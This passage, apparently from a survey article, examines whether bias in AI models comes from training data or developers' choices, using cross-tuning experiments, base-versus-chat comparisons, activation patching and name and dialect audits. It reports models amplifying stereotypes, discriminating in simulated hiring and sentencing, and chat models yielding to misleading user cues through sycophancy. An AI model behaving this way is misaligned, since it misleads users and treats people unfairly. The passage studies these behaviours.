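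Bias amplification means that a model's skew is larger than the skew in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found it in systems that label photographs. In one training set, 66% of the cooking pictures showed a woman cooking. A model trained on that set labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the new pictures it identified as cooking. The new pictures came from the same collection, so the true share of women should have been about the same. The skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 3.6 in a second task, which involved recognising objects.

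The skew probably grew partly because the model had to pick one answer. When a picture leaves the cook's gender unclear, the more common gender is the safest guess, so the majority's share grows. The same happens when a language model always writes its most likely pronoun. Without changing the photographs or the trained weights, Zhao and colleagues added a rule at the prediction step meant to keep each activity's gender ratio within five points of the ratio in the training set. This removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the extra skew therefore depended on how the system chose its answers, which developers decide.

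Other cases of amplification may come from an unfair comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written prompts, and the captioned web images it learned from. Women appeared in about 25% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the pictures the program drew of "an engineer". But people who write captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt that says only "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and women made up 10% of the engineers in the pictures with those captions, the same share as in the program's output.

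Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures for 62 occupations. They left out occupations whose skew had changed direction, and repeated the comparison using captions increasingly similar to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
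| Only the captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the program's amplification, because a caption that mentions a "female mechanic" specifies the gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. So the mismatch explains most of the apparent amplification, but for two of the four prompts, the amplification left after both restrictions was too large to attribute to chance.

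These findings don't help someone who types "engineer" and gets men in nine out of ten images, but they make it more likely that the bias came from a habit of the people who wrote the captions than from something the program added.

The 8.5 points that Thaler and colleagues found may have a similar explanation. Their prompts were also bare, while sentences in Dolma come with names, context and sometimes an explicit "female". They also counted individual words in the corpus but classified whole texts in the output, discarding any that mentioned both genders. They measured a fall in women's share rather than a move away from an even split, so fewer women among nannies would add to the figure even if it made the model less skewed. By these measures, women appeared less often in the base model's output than in the corpus, but it is uncertain how much of the gap the model itself created.

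### The same text in different models

Training several kinds of model on the same text is a more direct way to find what the model adds. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 243 small models on samples of Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 and 2024, some with added stereotyped sentences. 81 were n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the same few words in the training text. The other 162 were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, which can draw on all the earlier words using a mechanism called attention. They tested the models on 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A score of 0.5 means that the model gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs.

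N-gram models trained on the same text, plain Wikipedia, scored differently depending on their design. With the simplest method of smoothing, which is how such a model assigns probabilities to sequences it has never seen, models using two-word sequences scored 0.51 and those using six-word sequences scored 0.26. With a better method, the scores were 0.50 and 0.49.

The 0.26 probably does not reflect a real preference against stereotypes, because the scoring rule counts a tie as a win for the less stereotyped sentence, and ties may be common. Few six-word sequences in a new sentence will have occurred in the training text, and for the rest, simple smoothing gives every possible next word the same probability. Kabir and colleagues mention instability as a possible reason for the low scores.

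The results for transformers are more relevant to current models. Neither the number of layers nor the number of attention units made a detectable difference, but the type of attention did. Scores were on average 0.054 away from 0.5 with ordinary attention and 0.027 away with a sparser type that ignores more of the earlier words. The added sentences made up less than 0.1% of the text and hardly affected the n-gram models. But in one comparison they raised the average score of the small transformers from 0.43 to 0.52 and slightly lowered that of somewhat larger ones, from 0.51 to 0.49. The effect of the same sentences therefore depended on the design of the model that learned from them.

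The choice of text also had a large effect. Transformers with ordinary attention scored 0.34 on the 2018 sample and 0.47 on the 2020 sample. Kabir and colleagues attribute this difference to the date and conclude that data matter most, but the samples also differed in sentence length, which averaged 22 words in 2018 and 29 in 2020. Even the larger transformers had only 12 to 14 million weights, while a modern chat model has billions, so the effects may not be the same size in modern models.

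### What a correlation leaves open

The largest comparison of this kind so far, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), also concerns images. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a collection of captioned web pictures. A simple linear formula based on how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. This is good evidence that the counts can predict much of a model's skew, but it doesn't mean that the data caused 60–70% of the skew and the developers caused the rest.

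Different texts from the same society tend to contain the same stereotypes, so a model's stereotypes will often match a text it never learned from. This makes a correlation with any one text less informative about the source of the model's bias. Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests on a second set of word vectors, trained on Google News instead of the wider web. The two sets' associations between occupations and gender were closely correlated, at 0.88.

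OLMo's base model had no training text other than Dolma, so we know its associations came from there even without the correlation. The correlation doesn't show which documents mattered, though, and a developer needs to know that to filter out the cause. Sentences that put "he" next to "plumber" may have been the main source, or the model may have generalised from stories about fathers and sons who repair things. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing the bias in word vectors to its sources. The direct check is to remove the suspect documents and train again, which takes little compute for word vectors but a great deal for a model that learns from trillions of tokens.

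Most leading developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't compare the models that most people use with the text they learned from. Thaler and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in closed collections. They are probably right, but nobody outside OpenAI can count how often "she" appears near "engineer" in the text behind GPT-3.5-turbo. Open systems can have closed parts too. The versions of Stable Diffusion that Seshadri and colleagues studied interpret prompts with a component of CLIP, whose training data are not public. LAION-400M consists of links to pictures, so it shrinks as pages disappear. The copy that Girrbach and colleagues used, which was collected in September 2022, contained about nine-tenths of the original.

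## Experiments that change one stage of training at a time

Researchers can change one stage of training, keep the others fixed, and see whether the bias changes. Removing suspect documents and training again is one example. Such experiments can fill in the missing cells of the table with texts A and B and tunings X and Y. They are expensive, so researchers usually repeat only the cheaper later stages, or test checkpoints, which are copies of an unfinished model that some developers save during training and publish. Some of these researchers trace bias mainly to pretraining and others to post-training. Their findings conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they changed different things and measured different biases.

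### Two early results

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into whatever task it is later fine-tuned for. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify texts. One task was to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally said "he" as when it had said "she".

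The researchers then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. They removed gender associations from its word representations, added random noise to them, or discarded the pretraining and started from random weights. The gap for surgeons persisted no matter how much of the gender association they removed. Even without pretraining, the pattern of gaps across 28 occupations was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. Women did better, relative to men, in occupations where more of the fine-tuning biographies were about women, which suggested that these biographies were the main source of the gaps. But balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation hardly changed the gaps.

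The other task was to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers often flag harmless comments there because they contain a word such as "gay". Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned such words from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model kept almost the same pattern of bias, probably because it had already learned from web text that people use "gay" as an insult. A model without pretraining lost the pattern, but a few mentions in the fine-tuning data brought it back.

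Either source was therefore enough to produce the bias. The skew in the invented table needed both text A and tuning X, so replacing either one removed it. A researcher who changed only one stage at a time here would see the bias remain each time and wrongly conclude that neither stage mattered. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model without pretraining was much less accurate at the task (67% against 94%).

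A year later, evidence from newer models pointed to the later stages of training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, studied cognitive biases, which are systematic reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people. One is the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but they tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the $4,000 option has the higher expected value both times ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000). The bias score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that choose it when it is not.

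The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00. A version with instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.24, and a version that also had training on human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of the increase may come from the method. The researchers used the choices that the tuned models wrote out, but the base models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities those models gave to a fixed set of possible answers.

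### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three of the same researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Itzhak and colleagues started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction collections their developers had used to tune them. OLMo's collection, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on both collections, a method they call cross-tuning, and repeated each combination with three random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 cognitive biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect.

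The average scores for three of the biases show the kinds of result they got:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The framing effect is a change of answer when only the wording changes, such as "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both biases depended heavily on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Mental accounting means treating money differently according to arbitrary categories. Flan raised OLMo's score for this bias and slightly lowered T5's, though these scores also varied a good deal between random seeds.

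To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point. They then sorted the points into two groups, either by base model or by instruction data, and measured how well separated the groups were. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, *a* is the average distance to the other models in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the models in the other group:

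$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average *s* across all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when models are no nearer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only the pretraining score was clearly higher than chance would produce.

Both values are low. Two models with the same pretraining were on average about 11% closer together than two with different pretraining, and sharing instruction data brought models about 4% closer. Even when a clustering program chose the two groups itself, the value was only 0.104, so the points hardly form separate groups. When the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the values were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both above chance.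 Pretraining mattered more in this experiment, but "biases primarily originate from pretraining", one of the paper's headings, is a strong claim to base on such small values.

Chance also affected the scores, producing differences that neither the text nor anyone's prejudice explains. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the scores for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for the three random seeds.

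As a check, Itzhak and colleagues tested six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These models also grouped by pretraining. The check is useful because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the main experiment can't show which of the three is responsible. The Llama 2 and Mistral models are the same size, but six models tuned by different groups are a small and loosely controlled sample.

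The researchers also took shortcuts in the main experiment by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their versions correlated only moderately with the fully tuned originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The result is also weak evidence about social prejudice, because the average stereotyping score was close to zero in all four combinations.

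### Comparing base models with chat models

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied bias for or against countries by comparing the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They used 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. They put 28 pairs of countries into the scenarios, swapped the order of the names, and averaged the results so that a habit of choosing the first answer would cancel out.

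A model that favours China should name China when asked who was more justified and the other country when asked who was less justified. If it names the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Bladon and Bent therefore kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations. A looser threshold of 50% kept 75 scenarios, and the effects stayed in the same direction.

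The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base version scored −0.15 log-odds in favour of China, which is not clearly different from neutral, and its chat version scored +2.91. The final odds are e^2.91, or about 18 to 1 for China. The *change* is 3.06, which multiplies the odds by about 21, because the base model started slightly on the other side. (The paper's abstract gives 18 as the size of the shift, but that is the end point.)

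| Chinese model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their maker's side, with Yi as the exception. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen in 16 of 128 cases (binomial test, *p* = 0.125), which is weak evidence. A t-test, which also takes the size of the shifts into account, gives *p* = 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total shift. GLM's result is also doubtful, because its "base" version behaved so differently from the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction data. They left it out of their claim that base models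 are nearly neutral. Without GLM, the count would be five of six.

Post-training may also strengthen a preference that the base model already had. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compared base and chat versions of the same models as predictors of human views, reports that post-training made the answers far less variable and increased their absolute bias. The six base models other than GLM all leaned slightly away from China, by 0.15 to 0.73, where 0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1. If post-training doubled or tripled these preferences, all six would move further from China, whoever had made them. That could explain the direction of the shifts in the three Western models and Yi, but not in Qwen and Baichuan, which came to lean toward China. So the evidence for a maker's influence comes mostly from the Chinese models, above all Qwen.

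Qwen's preference for China looks real. It shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers instructed the model to be neutral, and it extended to invented countries, with Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" rated highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. But the answer format affects how much of the preference a user would see. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, the preference fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its actual choices then favoured China only about half the time, because it tended to pick answer B whichever country that was.

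The near-neutral scores of the base models are harder to interpret. Bladon and Bent concede that these models may hold biases that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal, and that post-training may have made the test sensitive to a bias that was already there. In the most extreme case, Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of 0.04% in English, so its preference between them is very weak evidence of whether it is biased.

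### Whether post-training means people

The experiment doesn't fully support the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. The difference between a base model and its chat version shows the combined effect of everything the developer did in between, much of which was more training on data. Other models may have written some of that data, as with Olmo 3. Bladon and Bent can't separate the effects of example answers, preference ratings and safety training, because the companies don't disclose enough. They also can't tell whether anyone at Alibaba wanted a model that favours China, since training a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests could have had that effect by accident.

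A bias in the base model could still come from people, since developers filter its training text. With Qwen 2.5, pretraining is not separate from the post-training of earlier models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Any bias those chat models had picked up in post-training could then enter the next base model through that text. Comparing Qwen's base and chat versions would lead researchers to attribute such a bias to pretraining.

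### Following a bias through training

Comparing two finished versions of a model doesn't show when in training a change occurred. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints from several families of open models, including OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is again the share of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence is more probable, here given as a percentage after adjusting for length. Most of their results come from two collections, CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs and StereoSet with 2,106.

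The scores rose early in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, they rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model learned to predict ordinary text well. In a more finely sampled run, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 44% after 1,000 training steps to 54% after 5,000 and 56% after 10,000. The score then stayed fairly level through midtraining and post-training, although some types of bias shifted a little.

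Before training, the network had random weights and had learned no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and only 21% of the religion pairs. Those figures must come from accidental features of the sentences, such as their particular words. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable baseline for a single type of bias, and the change in score during training is more informative. Over the first 10,000 steps, the gender score rose only from 57% to 60%, while the score for social class and occupation rose from 47% to 64%.

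Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together. They measured this in samples of the pretraining text with pointwise mutual information:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

Here *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often the two words occur within 40 words of each other, and the denominator is how often they would do so by chance. If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred together four times as often as they would by chance, the PMI would be 2. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI for "diligent" from the PMI for "lazy" and checked whether a larger difference went with a stronger preference in the model, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was not positive at the start of training, but it became positive within about 2,000 steps and remained so through post-training.

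This is still a correlation between a model and its text, but the timing makes it more convincing than a comparison with a finished model. It doesn't show that these word pairs caused the preference, because a model gets better at almost everything it learns from text during the same period.

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in their random seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44, from 46% to 65%. That category has only 72 pairs, so its range amounts to 14 pairs. The gender score also varied by 14 pairs, but out of 320, which is 4.38 points. If an audit finds a large bias in one small category of a single model, the bias may therefore be a chance result of training that wouldn't recur in a second run on the same text.

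### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test of training-data bias is to change the pretraining text and keep everything else fixed. Yahia and colleagues could do this with 25 models of a billion parameters each, which another project had trained on different mixtures of text. The results were mixed:

- Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.
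- Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another.
- A mixture of 75% of one collection and 25% of another scored 63.49% on StereoSet, higher than either collection alone (61.92% and 60.97%).

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The researchers trained with one seed for each mixture, and changing only the seed moved the overall score by up to 3.94 points in the other experiment, though its models were smaller. Each CrowS-Pairs score also has a margin of error of more than two points.

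Filtering a collection called DCLM-Baseline made a larger difference. A model trained on the unfiltered version scored 59.15% on CrowS-Pairs, while one trained on only the top 3%, as rated by a classifier for educational quality, scored 52.00%. The same filter lowered the StereoSet score by about two points. If this holds up with other seeds, a developer's choice of filter can change how stereotyped a base model is, even when the filter has nothing to do with stereotypes. In a comparison between stages, this would count as an effect of pretraining, which many readers would take to mean the web rather than the developer's filter.

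Yahia and colleagues conclude that removing bias effectively requires work during pretraining. But their results give developers little guidance about what to remove, because the same change helped in one collection or on one test and did harm in another.

### Activation patching

A model's scores could stay similar after post-training even if its internals changed. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to find which parts cause an output. They applied it to base and chat versions of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families.

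They first measured the strength of the stereotyped preference. The log-probability difference, or LPD, is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of its counterpart, averaged over many pairs. A positive value means that the model prefers the stereotype. They then ran each sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record its internal activity at every word and layer.
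2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, such as "Italy", so that the model can no longer properly recognise it.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean activity at one word and one layer.

If the preference returns in the patched run, the restored activity helped to cause it. The normalised indirect effect, or NIE, is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

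$$\text{NIE}=\frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

An NIE of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2's base model, the noise reduced the LPD from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the subject's activity in the first layer gave an NIE of 0.70, which corresponds to an LPD of about 0.21.

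The patterns of NIE across words and layers were similar before and after post-training. The researchers then patched clean activity from a base model into the corrupted run of its chat version, and vice versa. At the subject's first layer, the NIE was within 0.024 of its value with a model's own activity. The chat model could evidently use the base model's representation of the subject about as well as its own. The strength of the preferences changed modestly after post-training. For occupations, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen 2.5 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, though the fall could be due to chance.

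This is good evidence that post-training left these stereotypes largely in place, but it covers only part of the preference. In the OLMo 2 example, the noise removed about 40% of the LPD. The other 60%, which the NIE doesn't describe, remained even when the subject was unrecognisable, so it may reflect how common the words are or how natural the sentences sound. Post-training had also barely changed the weights of these models, so the first layer was likely to stay interchangeable anyway.

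*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar stability in Olmo 3. The individual units associated with social bias had almost the same distribution across the layers in eight post-training checkpoints. Because all eight come from after pretraining, the origin of the pattern can only be inferred.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they address different questions. *Instructed to Bias* is about how much bias increases after instruction tuning, and the later study is about why tuned models differ from one another, so both can be right. Cross-tuning compares one set of instructions with another, not with no instruction tuning. If Tulu-2 and Flan both increased a bias by the same amount, the models would still group by pretraining, and the increase wouldn't count as evidence that instruction data matters. Something like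 this seems to have happened on one measure of belief bias, where the original OLMo went from 0.00 to 0.53 after tuning and the original T5 from 0.03 to 0.39.

Bladon and Bent measured the effect of adding post-training, as the earlier study did. To find out whether Qwen's preference for China depends on its base model, researchers would have to train another base model, such as Llama, on Alibaba's post-training data, and train Qwen's base model on Meta's. If Llama then preferred China and Qwen did not, the evidence that post-training causes the preference would be much stronger.

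The kind of bias also matters. Gupta and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant cues mislead models by asking questions with and without a cue and counting how often the cue changed a right answer to the wrong one it suggested. Some cues, such as a user's remark that C is the answer, test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In four of the five model families tested, cues misled the base model less than 4% as often as the chat model.

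Two model families show how much the answer depends on the bias:

| Family | Stereotyped sentences | Favouring China | Right answers lost to a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Little overall change after pretraining | Not tested | 280 in the base model, about 7,150 in the chat model |
| Qwen 2.5 | Preferences changed by −4% to +10% (1.5B model) | −0.15 to +2.91 log-odds (7B model) | 5,580 in the base model, about 3,680 in the chat model (7B) |

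OLMo 2 7B had the same pretraining and post-training in both studies. Its stereotypes were present before post-training, but its susceptibility to misleading cues mostly appeared afterwards. This makes sense if stereotypes are word associations, which are common in web text, and models learn to give way to users mainly from conversations. Qwen's base model is the exception, because it was already susceptible to misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the text from earlier chat models may have contributed, but they couldn't test this.

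A bias that only appears after post-training could still have been latent in the base model. The belief-bias scores for valid arguments suggest that this happens. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03, yet tuning moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to +0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. The base models must have differed in some way that the test didn't detect until after tuning.

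Gupta and colleagues looked directly for a latent tendency to follow misleading cues. They took the prompts on which each chat model had given way or resisted, ran them through its base model, and tested whether they could predict from the base model's internal activity which group a prompt belonged to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cue improved the result by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four ordinary model families. The comparable signal in the chat models was 0.20 to 0.31 above guessing. So the base models held a faint trace of the tendency, and post-training seems to have created most of it. But the method looks for a single direction in the model's activity and could miss a tendency stored in a more complicated form. Nobody has published a similar search for Qwen's preference for China.

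The format of a test can also favour one conclusion. Comparing the probabilities of two complete sentences suits a base model, which learned to assign probabilities to text. But it may miss what post-training changes, because a chat model can still assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence while avoiding it in its answers. The comparison with Dolma showed that post-training reversed the gender skew in text that OLMo wrote itself. Multiple-choice questions can instead mismeasure the bias of a base model, which may not treat them as questions to answer. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, and found that the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. This can push the measured bias towards zero whatever the model has learned.

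Model size explains less of the disagreement, since the cross-tuning, country and cue experiments all used models with between 7 and 11 billion parameters and still got different results. But size limits how far the results apply. Yahia and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, and their patching experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion, so none of this work covers the much larger models that most people use. Many of those models' developers haven't released a base version, so outside researchers can't repeat even the simplest of these comparisons on them.

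## Audits of finished models, from outside and from inside

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still experiment on the finished version by changing one detail of the input and checking whether the output changes. A black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs, so anyone with an account can run one. A white-box audit also uses the weights and internal activity, which outsiders can study only if the developer has released them or grants access.

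### Matched pairs

Researchers used the usual black-box test for discrimination on people before language models existed. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They chose first names that were far more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records, and checked them by asking people in Chicago what race each name suggested. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the economists randomly gave one résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington.

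Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase from eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names, a rise that could be due to chance.

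Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap. It is much less clear why employers reacted to them. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers were inferring social class from the names, and they concluded that existing economic theories of discrimination explained their results poorly. They demonstrated discrimination without knowing what employers were thinking, and an auditor can likewise show that a model discriminates without knowing what happens inside it.

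Models are easier to test than employers, because an auditor can submit the same application twice under different names without arousing suspicion. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in all but 1,396 of them. It favoured the White name in 953 of those and the Black name in 443, so the gap was

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.12\text{ percentage points}.$$

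A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3.01 points, but its answer depended on the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out. Some probably came from reactions to particular names rather than to race, though the distinction would matter little to a rejected applicant.

Comparisons with human recruiters also need to account for the average rate at which applicants are accepted. If employers call back 8% of applicants, a gap of two points is a quarter of the average rate. If a model accepts 56%, as the models in one later audit did, the same gap is less than a twenty-fifth of the average rate. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger in points than the 1.6-point gap measured among human recruiters, but this doesn't establish that the model was more biased.

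### Dialect and indirect questions

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect rather than names as a clue to race. They borrowed the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their main material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

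They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. A general bias against non-standard writing does not explain these results, because the pattern was too weak for texts in Appalachian English and texts with errors.

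When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable, especially from models trained on human feedback. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. But the results fit the explanation that developers trained the models on the kind of question they expected people to ask about race, and few of them were thinking about dialect.

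Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to web text, including parodies of African American English, but they didn't test this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research that also points to developers' choices. Filters remove a disproportionate share of writing in the dialect from training collections, where such writing can make up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, are on average four percentage points less accurate on texts in the dialect. Any of these could contribute to the result, and the matched guise measures only their combined effect.

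*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same tweets on three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When shown one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard English version as more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, while the difference in "determination" was negligible. When the models were shown both versions together, the differences in DeepSeek-V3's ratings grew by about half on average. Several other versions of Llama showed no consistent increase.

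Telling the model which dialect it was reading often made the bias worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that models give kinder answers when race is explicit, because the two experiments made different things explicit. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans with no tweet in the prompt, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and named its dialect. A model could easily have learned to produce polite statements about a group and still rate that group's writing as less articulate. The prejudice therefore persisted beyond the models in the first study, but the three newer models all date from 2024, so these results don't show how the leading models of 2026 behave.

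Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 appeared unbiased on three standard tests, but not on an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test. In the adapted version, the model receives two names or groups and a list of words, and has to put one of the two next to each word. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score as

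$$\text{score}=p_1+p_2-1,$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each kind of word that the model pairs in the stereotyped way. Suppose the names are Ben and Julia, with eight science words and eight arts words. A model that gives Ben seven of the science words and Julia six of the arts words scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or about 0.63. Random answers average 0, and a model that gives every word to Ben also scores 0.

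A high score shows that the model has learned an association, but not that it uses the association to make decisions. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions, and *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the word scores predicted them. This means that an auditor who only asks a model for its opinion of a stereotype may learn mostly how the developer trained it to answer such questions.

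### How the question changes the measured bias

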